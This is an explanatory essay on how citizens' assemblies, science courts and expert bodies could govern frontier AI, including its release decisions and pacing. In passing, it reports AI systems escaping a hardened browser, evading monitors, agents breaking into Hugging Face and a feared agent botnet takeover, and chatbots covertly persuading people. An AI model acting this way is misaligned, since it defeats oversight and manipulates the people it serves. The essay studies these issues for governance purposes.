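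Citizens can still influence a fast decision if they set the rule beforehand and leave experts to apply it. This fits the suggestion in *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* to separate the tasks that people group together as AI governance.

However, a new model can raise a question that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee. Astra was better than its predecessor at refusing forbidden requests but harder to monitor, so a rule about refusals might have allowed its release while a rule about monitoring forbade it. The rules would need a default for such cases. A sensible one would be to delay the release until somebody has consulted the public, because otherwise developers would benefit from every gap in the rules.

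A standing panel could fill these gaps quickly. Ter-Minassian notes that ancient Athens drew a council of 500 citizens by lot every year, and that they met daily in specialised committees and consulted experts. A panel on AI might have 40 members who learn the basics in their first month and then meet online for two evenings whenever a developer reports a model like Astra. This would avoid recruiting and training a new group each time. But after a year of listening to evaluators and company staff, the members would think less like the general public. Lobbyists would also know whom to approach; activists lobbied members of the French convention near its venue. Replacing a quarter of the panel every three months would limit both problems but require more training.

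The argument about speed also depends on a fixed release date, but OpenAI chose when to release Astra and could have waited ten weeks if the public had needed that long. The delay would have done some harm, particularly to defenders who wanted to use the model to repair flaws. Speed is a much better reason to leave the public out of an emergency, such as an AI agent that has broken into another company's systems. Engineers should stop the agent at once and explain their actions afterwards.

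### Secrecy

Publishing exactly how Astra broke out of a hardened web browser would help criminals do the same, so OpenAI couldn't show the method to an assembly that met in public. The assembly probably wouldn't need to see it, though. If citizens know what damage a successful attempt to trick a model could do, they can judge whether refusing 91.5% of attempts is enough, without reading the ones that succeeded.

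Citizens who read a summary depend on its author to include what matters. Those who relied on Anthropic's public risk report, for instance, would have had no way to notice that it left out the examples that worried METR.

Grand juries in the United States suggest a remedy, since their members are ordinary residents who hear evidence behind closed doors and must keep it secret. An assembly could likewise choose two or three of its members, subject to a background check, to sit with the evaluators and read the confidential reports. They would compare the full report with the summary, without repeating any tests, and tell the other members whether the summary was misleading. They could notice that a company had left out its worst examples without having a computer science degree.

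A background check might exclude people with a criminal record or relatives abroad, who may have particular reasons to worry about how governments use AI. Two or three laypeople surrounded by specialists may also defer to them. The rest of the assembly would have to trust the lay members' account, as readers have to trust METR's. The arrangement would be worthwhile only if the lay members could say publicly that they disagreed with the evaluators, even when they couldn't give all their reasons.

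Secrecy can also cut the public off from experts. For example, a citizens' assembly can't question a specialist whose employer won't let her speak. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) warn in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that it could become harder to hear what researchers think, because companies increasingly dominate AI research and are likely to have an interest in secrecy.

### Steering and science courts

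Whoever picks the experts and writes the briefing can influence what citizens conclude without telling them anything false. If the organiser of a citizens' assembly invites three cybersecurity researchers and no economist, the members will probably worry more about hackers than about jobs. Some members of the French convention suspected their experts of steering them, and those experts never had to debate each other.

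The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk wants experts to argue with each other in front of citizens. She has revived the idea of a science court, which the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed in the 1960s. His court would have had scientists as judges. Hers would have a jury of citizens and work roughly like this:

1. A group petitions the court with a policy question and argues for one side. It recruits scientists to support its case, partly with public money.
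2. The court's own staff argue for the other side and recruit scientists of their own.
3. The scientists question each other, which helps to show how uncertain they are and what evidence they rely on.
4. A jury of randomly selected citizens tests what it has heard against its own values and chooses one of the two positions.

Stern's (2022) review of Pamuk's book *Politics and Expertise* describes the first two steps. Pamuk explained the others in an Undark interview, *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), and in a Persuasion essay, *What Happens When the Scientists Disagree?* The jury's recommendation would not be binding.

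For AI, a campaign group might petition for a rule requiring developers to hold back any model that can evade its monitors. Developers would not control the question, and no one would have to find neutral experts, which Cambridge's city manager doubted he could do in 1976. Each side would have a strong reason to point out what the other had left out.

A choice between two positions suits AI releases badly. A juror who preferred to release the model to a few hundred trusted security teams couldn't vote for that. Equal time can also make a fringe view look as well supported as the mainstream one. Stern wonders how a court would represent diverse enough interests, and points out that jurors in a legal trial are ideally unbiased. Bias seems less serious when the question is how much risk to accept, because the jurors are then there to express their own values. The jury does have to be large enough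 to include people with different values.

A little practical experience comes from a course that Ellad Tadmor, a professor at the University of Minnesota, has taught since 2018. Students research both sides of an issue, such as federal investment in nuclear power, and present them to a jury of local volunteers. According to Gavi's *Could ‘Science Courts’ help build public trust?*, one juror trusted what he heard because he saw the students as impartial. A scientist recruited by an AI company or a campaign group would find that trust much harder to earn.

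Pamuk's other, simpler proposal is to let members of scientific advisory committees publish minority opinions instead of always making a unanimous recommendation, according to Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024). If two members of the UN Panel thought its report understated a risk, they could say so in a two-page opinion, and an assembly reading the report would know to ask about that risk.

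### When a chatbot gives the briefing

Some organisers now use AI in the deliberation itself. Stanford's forum on AI glasses used a chatbot that drew only on a vetted briefing, but a less careful organiser could use one to steer participants.

AI systems have become very good at persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot that covertly argued against people's views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up moved opinion by the equivalent of only 1 percentage point over eight weeks. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade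 people moved it by 21 points.

A chatbot at a forum falls between the two. Participants question it directly about the subject, but they expect information rather than an argument. If a slanted chatbot had even half the effect of the open conversation, it could outweigh much of what participants learned from each other. For comparison, the largest shift in support or opposition in the earlier AI glasses results was 18 points, though the two studies measured opinion differently.

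Organisers could check for this by giving the chatbot to a random half of the small groups and comparing how opinions changed. They could also publish the chatbot's answers, with participants' names removed, so that critics could look for a slant. They should not use a company's own model to brief citizens about whether that company's models are safe.

AI could also replace the participants. A company with four weeks to spare might be tempted to simulate a citizens' assembly in minutes. Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise such substitutes for genuine participation in an essay for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. A simulation may predict people's views, but it doesn't let them influence the decision. It would also let a developer use its own product to approve that product.

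### Where experts and the public disagree

Citizens who have enough time, honest summaries and a fair briefing may still disagree with the experts, and several surveys show how far apart the two groups start. In 2024, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 AI researchers around the world that year and compared some of their answers with earlier polls of the British public. In May and June 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked how likely AI was to cause a major disaster by 2050, defined as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

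| | AI experts | Public | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% | McClain and colleagues |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% | McClain and colleagues |
| Very worried about AI eliminating jobs | 25% | 56% | McClain and colleagues |
| Very worried about AI giving people inaccurate information | 70% | 66% | McClain and colleagues |
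| The risks of AI outweigh its benefits | 9% | 28% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| Median estimate of the chance of a major AI disaster by 2050 | 62% | 35% | Forecasting Research Institute |

The public is more pessimistic than experts about AI in general but thinks a major disaster is much less likely than experts do. Both groups share many of the same worries. In the comparison by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers and the British public chose the same top three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. In the American survey, more than half of each group feared the government would regulate AI too little.

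The experts also disagree among themselves. In the American survey, 63% of male experts expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 36% of female experts. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that companies would use AI responsibly, but only 39% of those working for companies agreed. So the apparent gap between experts and the public can depend on which experts are surveyed.

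### Information, exposure or values?

Some gaps between experts and the public come from missing information. Among the American experts, 79% thought that people in the US interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 27% of the public thought they did so themselves. Many people probably don't realise that AI selects what they see on social media. Organisers can test for this kind of gap by briefing people and asking them again. Better information won't necessarily reassure people, because they would worry more if they took the experts' forecasts of disaster seriously.

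Experts can lack information too. The British public's fourth most common worry was that AI would make customer service worse, while the researchers' fourth was that it would reduce social contact. People who have struggled to get past a company's chatbot know something about AI that its designers may not. O'Donovan and colleagues reject the old habit of blaming public mistrust on ignorance.

Other gaps between experts and the public come from different exposure to harm. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could imagine self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Learning what experts think wouldn't comfort him. In the survey by McClain and colleagues, 62% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck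 drivers, compared with 33% of the public. An AI researcher can share his forecast and still look forward to the technology, because the job at risk isn't hers.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI's risks. But the panel assigned the most responsibility for addressing those risks to developers, governments and other rule-makers.

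Finally, people may agree about who will be affected and how, and still want different things. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) tried to measure such differences in *Misalignments in AI Perception*. They asked 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts to rate possible developments, such as AI making decisions about medical treatment. Participants rated the risk to themselves, the benefit, and how good or bad each development would be overall. On a scale from −100 to +100, the average overall rating was about −20 for the public and −4 for the experts.

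The researchers then estimated how much risk and benefit each contributed to the overall rating. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk for the experts, but only twice as much for the public. It is tempting to conclude that the public likes AI less because it cares more about risk, but the study's own figures point elsewhere. For the public, the equation is roughly:

overall rating = −3.6 + 0.703 × benefit − 0.361 × risk

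The public's average ratings were −5.2 for benefit and 34.7 for risk, which gives an overall rating of −20. The experts' averages were 15.3 and 19.3. If the public kept its own weights but saw AI's benefits and risks as the experts do, its overall rating would be about 0, slightly higher than the experts' own. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from how risky and useful each group thinks AI will be, rather than from how they weigh the two. This is a rough calculation based on a small group of experts, some recruited through the researchers' own contacts.

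The survey asked about risk "for you personally", so a professor and a truck driver can give different answers and both be right. Different answers therefore don't mean the public is misinformed.

Each explanation calls for a different response. If information is missing, officials should provide it and ask again. If values differ, there is no mistake for a briefing to correct, so people have to vote or bargain. If exposure to harm differs, the government can change who bears the harm, for instance by making companies that replace drivers pay to retrain them, or it can give the people most at risk a stronger say.

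Deliberation can help identify the cause of a disagreement, but it won't resolve every one. In *The urban right to AI*, Mushkani (2026) asked Montréal residents to judge pictures of streets, partly to train an AI model to predict such judgements. Discussion brought the residents closer together on some criteria but not all. Mushkani argues that a city should record the remaining disagreements instead of treating them as errors in the data. An assembly on AI could do the same by reporting how many members dissented and why.

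Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports on a September poll of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%), and only 8% said it was developing too slowly. Someone may think AI is moving too fast because she has read an exaggerated story about it, because she expects to lose her job, or because she would give up faster medical progress for more safety. Answers to this single question show that many people are uneasy, but not why, or what they would give up to slow AI down.

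### How officials can use one against the other

An official who receives conflicting advice can choose the answer she already preferred. If experts call a model safe and citizens want to delay it, she can say the public doesn't understand the technology. If citizens want the model and experts don't, she can say unelected specialists shouldn't overrule the people. Two advisory bodies may restrict her less than one would, because she can nearly always find support from one of them. Minority opinions would give her even more to choose from.

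She can also misclassify questions, calling a risk limit "technical" to keep citizens out of it, or calling a test result "one opinion among many" so that she can ignore the evaluators. Or she can delay by waiting for the scientists to agree, then consulting the public until the scientists' evidence is out of date.

The best protection is for the person deciding whether to release a model to commit to how she will decide before anyone knows what the experts and citizens will say. She could promise to accept the experts' estimate of how likely the model is to help someone hack a hospital, to accept the citizens' limit on that likelihood, and to hold the model back until she has both. If she broke the promise, everyone would see it.

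Such a promise does little to restrain a leader who is willing to overrule both the experts and the public, since he has no need to set them against each other. Ortutay and Sanders report that by October 2026, even leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites another poll, in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. President Trump nevertheless threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory powers against companies that tried to slow down. He argued that China might gain an advantage, but fewer than half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll considered competition with China a very important priority.

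## Could a citizens' assembly set the pace of frontier AI?

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Amodei feared that this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

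Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take long enough to make each model safe, and that outside evaluators confirm it. He doesn't want companies to stop training models. Once every frontier company has evaluators inside, he wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so it would need government support. Democratic governments would also try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. He believes that if all this gave researchers even an extra year or two, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

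Within hours Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, according to Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They wanted the option of slowing down, which is a more modest request than a slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was blunter, writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

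How much to slow AI development is partly a value judgement. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right, people would die because of a year's delay, even if the delay prevented a catastrophe. Altman has said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits, but as Austin points out, nobody elected him to make that choice.

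### Evaluators and a witness

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose that a global citizens' assembly should help decide that pace. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist who argues that varied groups solve problems well, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), they and Andrew Sorota made a case for governing AI through randomly chosen citizens.

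Landemore and Tang describe two races, one between companies and one between the United States and China. The race between countries helps sustain the race between companies, because American companies and officials argue that China would win if binding rules slowed them down. To end either race, they say, the competitors need a way to verify each other's actions and a witness they all believe. Evaluators inside the companies can start to provide the verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and write the risk thresholds they use, so their word won't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. The assembly would be the witness, reflecting humanity's diversity and independent of both the companies and national governments.

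An assembly can't inspect a training run, so it would have to share the work with evaluators. Its members could decide how sure evaluators must be that one generation of models is safe before a company trains the next, and the evaluators could report whether each company had waited. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could also set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately. For example, if a company didn't wait because it thought a rival had cheated, the assembly could say whether that was a fair excuse.

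### The stag hunt in numbers

Landemore and Tang compare both races to a "stag hunt", a game theory problem named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Each of them could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. Nobody prefers the hare, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after one too. Here the stag is a slower and safer frontier, and the hare is the lead a company or country can gain by racing.

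Suppose, for example, that two competitors each get a payoff of 4 if both hold back. Whoever races gets 3 whatever the other does, and whoever holds back alone gets 0.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | You 4, rival 4 | You 0, rival 3 |
| **You race** | You 3, rival 0 | You 3, rival 3 |

If both hold back, neither gains by racing, since its payoff would fall from 4 to 3. But if both race, neither gains by stopping alone, since its payoff would fall from 3 to 0. The race can therefore continue even though both would be better off if both held back.

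If the rival holds back with probability q, holding back is worth 4 × q on average and racing is worth 3. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if you are more than 75% sure that the rival will hold back too. For example, holding back is worth 2.4 at 60%, which is less than racing, and 3.6 at 90%, which is more.

With other payoffs, the necessary level of trust is:

(racing − holding back alone) / (both holding back − holding back alone)

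| Situation | Both hold back | Hold back alone | Race | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 4 | 0 | 3 | 75% |
| You catch a cheating rival early and can catch up | 4 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| Racing is more dangerous than people thought | 4 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| Falling behind is a disaster | 4 | −3 | 3 | 86% |
| A slowdown preserves your rival's lead | 3.3 | 0 | 3 | 91% |

Verification can give each side more reason to believe that the other is holding back, which raises q. It can also reduce the harm from being cheated, because a company that learns of the cheating within a week falls less far behind than one that learns of it after a year. The assembly is meant to make the evidence from verification believable to a competitor who distrusts the evaluators or their employers.

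Trust is harder to achieve with more competitors, since a single defector is enough to make joint restraint fail. If five rivals decide independently, each must be about 94% likely to hold back for there to be a 75% chance that all five do.

### Does the real race have these payoffs?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes a gloomier comparison, to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if just one number changes, so that racing against a rival who holds back is worth 5 instead of 3. You should then race even if you are certain that your rival won't, so no evaluator or assembly can solve the problem by providing reassurance.

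President Trump seems to see the competition with China this way. In September he rejected calls for a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. Landemore and Tang think a lead would be temporary and might ruin everyone, including whoever held it. They disagree with him largely about facts, such as how long a lead would last and how likely a disaster is, and randomly selected citizens have no special ability to settle those questions.

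The agreement between Amodei and Altman doesn't settle the matter either, because a company that would profit from its rivals' restraint has a reason to call for a slowdown whether or not it intends to slow down itself. Better evidence would be a commitment that requires the company to give something up, such as publishing a date before which it won't train its next model, provided its rivals do the same.

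The two sides may also face different payoffs. Amodei says that a coordinated slowdown could work without sacrificing the United States' lead. That makes it more appealing in Washington and less appealing in Beijing, where officials might see it as a promise to stay in second place. In the last row of the table, the side that is behind still gains from a slowdown, but so little that it has to be 91% sure its rival will slow down too. If a slowdown were worth less than 3 to China, it would race no matter how much it trusted the United States.

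A penalty can turn a prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt. If racing against a restrained rival is worth 5, a penalty of 2 lowers that to 3. If inspectors catch only half of the violations, the penalty has to be 4. Congress could give a regulator the power to penalize American companies in this way. Nobody has that power over both the United States and China, although each country could threaten to race again or to withhold something the other needs, such as chips or the materials for making them.

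### Would anyone follow the assembly?

Landemore and Tang argue that frontier AI development is a stag hunt, in which each side will want to hold back if it believes the others will too. The sides therefore need assurance rather than coercion, and an assembly with no legal power could be enough to provide it. This works only if Landemore and Tang are right about the payoffs and governments find the assembly credible.

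A citizens' assembly might not convince a rival country that AI developers are holding back. The assembly would know only what evaluators told it, so a Chinese official who distrusts the evaluators has little reason to trust the assembly. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy their intermediate-range missiles, each sent its own inspectors to the other's sites. An assembly is more useful for defining what the inspectors should look for. "Holding back" could mean a six-month gap between models or a limit on computing power, and each side will suspect the other of choosing the definition that suits it. Both might more easily accept a limit that neither wrote, although a group of neutral scientists could also propose one.

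Choosing members by lottery would also cause problems. In an assembly of 100 that matched the world's population, about 17 members would come from China and 4 from the United States. Many Americans would object to letting such a body set the pace for American companies. Equal numbers from the two countries might please both governments, but the assembly would no longer match the world's population. China's government would also have to let the organisers recruit freely, and members would need to know that they could vote against their own government's position without getting into trouble at home. Secret votes would help, but they wouldn't protect members who argued against that position in the assembly's discussions.

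The assembly might have more influence through voters. In the five national polls that Hendrix collected, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In another poll, cited by Austin, 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while the country put safeguards in place. A global assembly would add little by agreeing with them, but it could add terms that a politician could then defend, such as how long a delay people would accept and what they would give up for it. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (2025), Reema Patel and Rich Wilson similarly describe an institution that would activate and educate millions of people. That is a more plausible way to influence Washington than a declaration by a hundred people.

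Public pressure may also weaken as AI improves. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* discusses a warning by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine that powerful people will lose their incentive to invest in others once AI can replace human workers. Governments need their citizens' labour and taxes now, so they may be more likely to listen to an assembly this decade than later.

### Is there enough time?

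The danger Amodei described could arrive between March and September 2027. France's climate convention took about eight months, not counting recruitment, and it involved only one country and one language. A global assembly that started recruiting today would probably finish after the period it was supposed to influence.

Organisers could save time by using existing assemblies. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists several designs for involving citizens worldwide, including an expert group funded to commission discussions of AI from other bodies. A standing assembly on climate change could take up AI's environmental effects. Alternatively, partners in many countries could hold local discussions to a common plan and combine the results in a global report, which is close to what the Citizens' Track intends.

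Landemore has also suggested asking people through the chatbots they already use. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June, and Google's Gemini has more than 900 million. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* quotes her observation that no government or broadcaster has ever been in two-way contact with so many people at once. Asking people this way could produce answers in days. But the companies would be asking their own customers about a slowdown in their own business, using products that are very good at persuasion, and people without internet access would have no say. An independent organisation could address some of these problems by writing the questions, keeping the answers and comparing them with a random sample. The exercise would still be a very large poll, since most users would answer without hearing evidence or other people's arguments.

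### Who would choose the experts?

Most people who know how companies train the newest models work for those companies or depend on them for access. The companies could steer the assembly's conclusions if they supplied its speakers, and could dismiss those conclusions as uninformed if the assembly heard only outsiders.

The UN Panel could provide a first briefing. Its members come from every region, and its duty not to recommend policies would be an advantage here. For the disputed questions, the United States and China could each nominate a third of the speakers and let them question each other, with the assembly's members choosing the rest. Each government would then know that its own experts had heard the others make their case. Company secrets would remain a problem. Evaluators could tell the assembly that a limit was workable, but Anthropic's cuts to METR's November assessment show that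 they might not be free to explain why.

### The case for local assemblies

Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext promotes citizens' assemblies but doubts that a global one is worth the money. Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025) argue in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence* that no global public authority "with teeth" exists to enforce such an assembly's decisions. They also find that global exercises produce vague advice. The declaration from the global climate assembly contained seven one-sentence statements, including one that called the Paris Agreement "humanity's best chance" and demanded that everyone enforce it. Verhulst and Chwalisz struggle to identify any concrete effect beyond the experience of those who took part.

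They would spend the money on assemblies closer to where people use AI. Residents know local conditions, and they are more likely to trust a decision if they can watch officials make it and influence the result. Local discussions can also establish what Verhulst and Chwalisz call a social licence, a community's informal consent to a system, which legal compliance alone doesn't provide. A town could decide how its clinics use AI, or a university could set rules for students and teachers. A database kept by the GovLab, which Verhulst co-founded, lists 153 local efforts to govern AI. In the speech that DemNext summarised, Chwalisz also said that local governments can test a policy and adapt it quickly.

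Landemore and Tang can reply that a stag hunt doesn't need an enforcer. The enforcement objection is therefore decisive if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but much weaker otherwise. The vagueness objection applies either way. A rival can check compliance with "no company should start training a larger model until evaluators have studied the last one for six months", but "Humanity should develop AI carefully" would reassure nobody.

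Local assemblies have a different limit. Residents of Lyon can decide what AI their hospitals buy, but not how fast a company in San Francisco trains its next model. Local assemblies can influence the pace of frontier AI mainly through land and electricity. Snohomish County used real power when it paused data centres, and if hundreds of counties did the same, they would slow the whole industry. But a ban on data centres would hold up computers that read X-rays as well as those that train frontier models, and companies could build elsewhere.

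Verhulst and Chwalisz don't reject global governance, and they also want assemblies to inform EU policy. The European Commission can enforce that policy by restricting a model's sale across 27 countries. An assembly on the pace of AI would therefore have a much clearer audience in Brussels than at the UN, although it could represent only Europeans.

### Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board

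Some governments would rather have an international body of officials and specialists set the pace. In September 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said a worldwide body for "technology stability", modelled on the Financial Stability Board, would make sense. On 22 September his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had raised the idea with the other G7 countries and with members of the G20. The new body would evaluate AI models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

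Those two descriptions don't quite match. The FSB (2026) coordinates national financial authorities and international standard-setting bodies and promotes the policies they agree on, but it doesn't inspect banks itself. An AI body closely modeled on it would write common testing rules and leave each country to apply them, which would do little in countries with no regulator for AI models. A board that tested models itself would be more useful for verification, but it would need access to the companies' most valuable secrets, and governments would have to agree on what would happen if a model failed.

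Solomon's board would have advantages over an assembly as a witness. Its staff could test a model themselves instead of relying on someone else's account, and governments would be more likely to believe people they had helped to appoint. But the board must include China to affect the race between countries. China belongs to the G20 and the Financial Stability Board but not to the G7, so it matters a great deal which group Canada persuades first.

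The United States is also an obstacle to this plan. Canada and 19 other countries called for stronger oversight of AI in a joint statement at the UN on 22 September, while the US government rejected any push to regulate it (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). On 3 December, Solomon was still saying that countries needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

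A board of specialists would also need someone to tell it how much risk is too much. Landemore and Tang's assembly is better suited to deciding that than to acting as a witness between rivals, and it could start before the board exists. Twenty governments have said they want stronger oversight, and they could commission an assembly from their own populations without waiting for the United States or China. The assembly's limit wouldn't bind either country, but it would give the board a figure that no AI company had set.

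## Where in the AI lifecycle is each most needed?

Decisions about AI range from whether to limit the pace of frontier development, before a company trains a model, to whether a county office should use that model to assess housing benefit claims. Specialists are most needed to test models for dangerous capabilities, because few other people can. The public has most to contribute to decisions about whether to build a system, what rules it should follow and how it is used on particular people.

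Most participatory projects stop too early to cover all of this. OECD reports that they mainly involve communities in design, data collection and model development, and often dissolve at launch, which leaves the builder or buyer in control. One workable division of labour over the whole lifecycle is:

| Stage | Decision | What experts know | What affected people know | Workable form | Who decides |
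|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to build | Is this the right answer to the problem? | What the technology can do and what else might work | What the problem is like to live with | Independent engineer briefs a small panel | Elected body or company board |
| Data and design | What goes in, and what counts as success? | Gaps and bias in the data | Which records are wrong or private | Data audit and paid workshops | Builder and buyer |
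| Behaviour rules | What should the model do when people disagree? | Effects across millions of users | What they find useful or intrusive | Expert briefing, then public deliberation on draft rules | Developer, within the law |
| Capability tests | Could the model do serious harm? | How to bring out hidden abilities | Which harms matter most to them | Outside evaluators, with a limit set in public beforehand | Evaluators report the result |
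| Release | Is the remaining risk below the limit? | How reliable the tests and safeguards are | How much risk they accept | Expert report checked against the limit | Regulator, or developer if there is none |
| Use in a service | Should it do this job for these people? | Error rates and legal duties | What a mistake would do to them | Rights assessment with affected groups | Organisation using it |
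| Monitoring | Is it still safe, or must it stop? | Logs and attacks | Harms that the logs miss | Joint review of incidents | Engineers pause it, the user organisation restarts it |
| Withdrawal | When should it end? | Cost and security of an old system | Who depends on it | Technical review and hearing on a fixed date | Whoever approved its use |

### An invented example

Suppose a county in the European Union has 250,000 residents and handles 20,000 benefit claims a year. A software company (the vendor) offers it an assistant built on a general-purpose model from a large AI developer. The assistant would answer residents' questions, read the documents they upload and recommend to a caseworker whether to approve or refuse each claim. The county, the vendor and the figures are hypothetical, but a Dutch city already uses simpler software for a similar job.

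### Deciding to build

The county takes six weeks to decide a claim, and the vendor promises to cut that to two. An independent engineer can judge whether the promise is realistic, but claimants may know that it addresses the wrong problem. Suppose the county pays a dozen claimants to meet for two evenings, and they explain that most of the delay comes from staff asking for the same payslips twice. The engineer could then tell the council that a shared document store would save three weeks at a tenth of the price. Testing the assistant later would not reveal this, because by then the council would have stopped looking at alternatives.

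The elected council should make this decision, since it spends public money and voters can remove it. In this example, the council buys the document store and also buys the assistant to save another week. For a frontier model, the equivalent decision is whether to train it and how fast, and only a few companies and governments can control that.

### Data and design

Mushkani offers some evidence of what residents can add to a design. Over two years, he worked with 30 community organisations in Montréal to collect 37,710 comparisons between AI-generated pictures of public spaces, and used them to retrain an image generator. When residents compared the retrained model's pictures with the original's, they preferred the retrained model in 700 of 2,100 judgements and the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. Residents therefore chose the retrained model in 70% of the judgements where they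 had a preference, but they had none in more than half, so the improvement was modest for two years' work.

People may also want to keep some data out of AI systems. The OECD describes a project with Kalinga State University in the Philippines that lets Indigenous communities control how others digitise and use their traditional knowledge. An engineer can say which data would improve a model, but not whether a community should share them. Involving people properly is expensive. In Malawi, where researchers from New York University are working with local partners to build a voice-based system for reporting crises, travel, translation and payments to participants cost more than a typical AI development budget.

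The county's vendor wants to tune the assistant on five years of past decisions. A statistician notices that these include very few claims from self-employed people. A benefits adviser remembers that for two of those years the office wrongly told self-employed people they couldn't apply. Without that explanation, the statistician might have concluded that self-employed people rarely needed help.

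### Rules for how a model behaves

Developers write rules for how their models should respond, for instance when someone asks for a political speech or an explicit story. In 2023, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic held a public vote on such rules and trained an experimental model on those that won broad support. About half of the public's ideas overlapped with rules Anthropic already had. The experimental model showed less social bias than a comparison model and was about as good at language and mathematics. The project also led to a small but unusually traceable change in Anthropic's released models. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights.

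OpenAI publishes its rules for model behavior in the Model Spec, which it had already revised in response to outside feedback before it tried a more systematic method. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, in 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States. Participants didn't read the Model Spec. Each ranked four possible replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on contentious subjects and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

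The 80% agreement rate may overstate how well the written rules match public opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from human preference data, which likely influenced how it read the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training.

OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and checked whether it increased agreement. In the other, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted the wording. The researcher inferred that participants would want a model to pick up an indirect hint of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference, but the researcher's method would not work for a million participants because no researcher could read all their answers.

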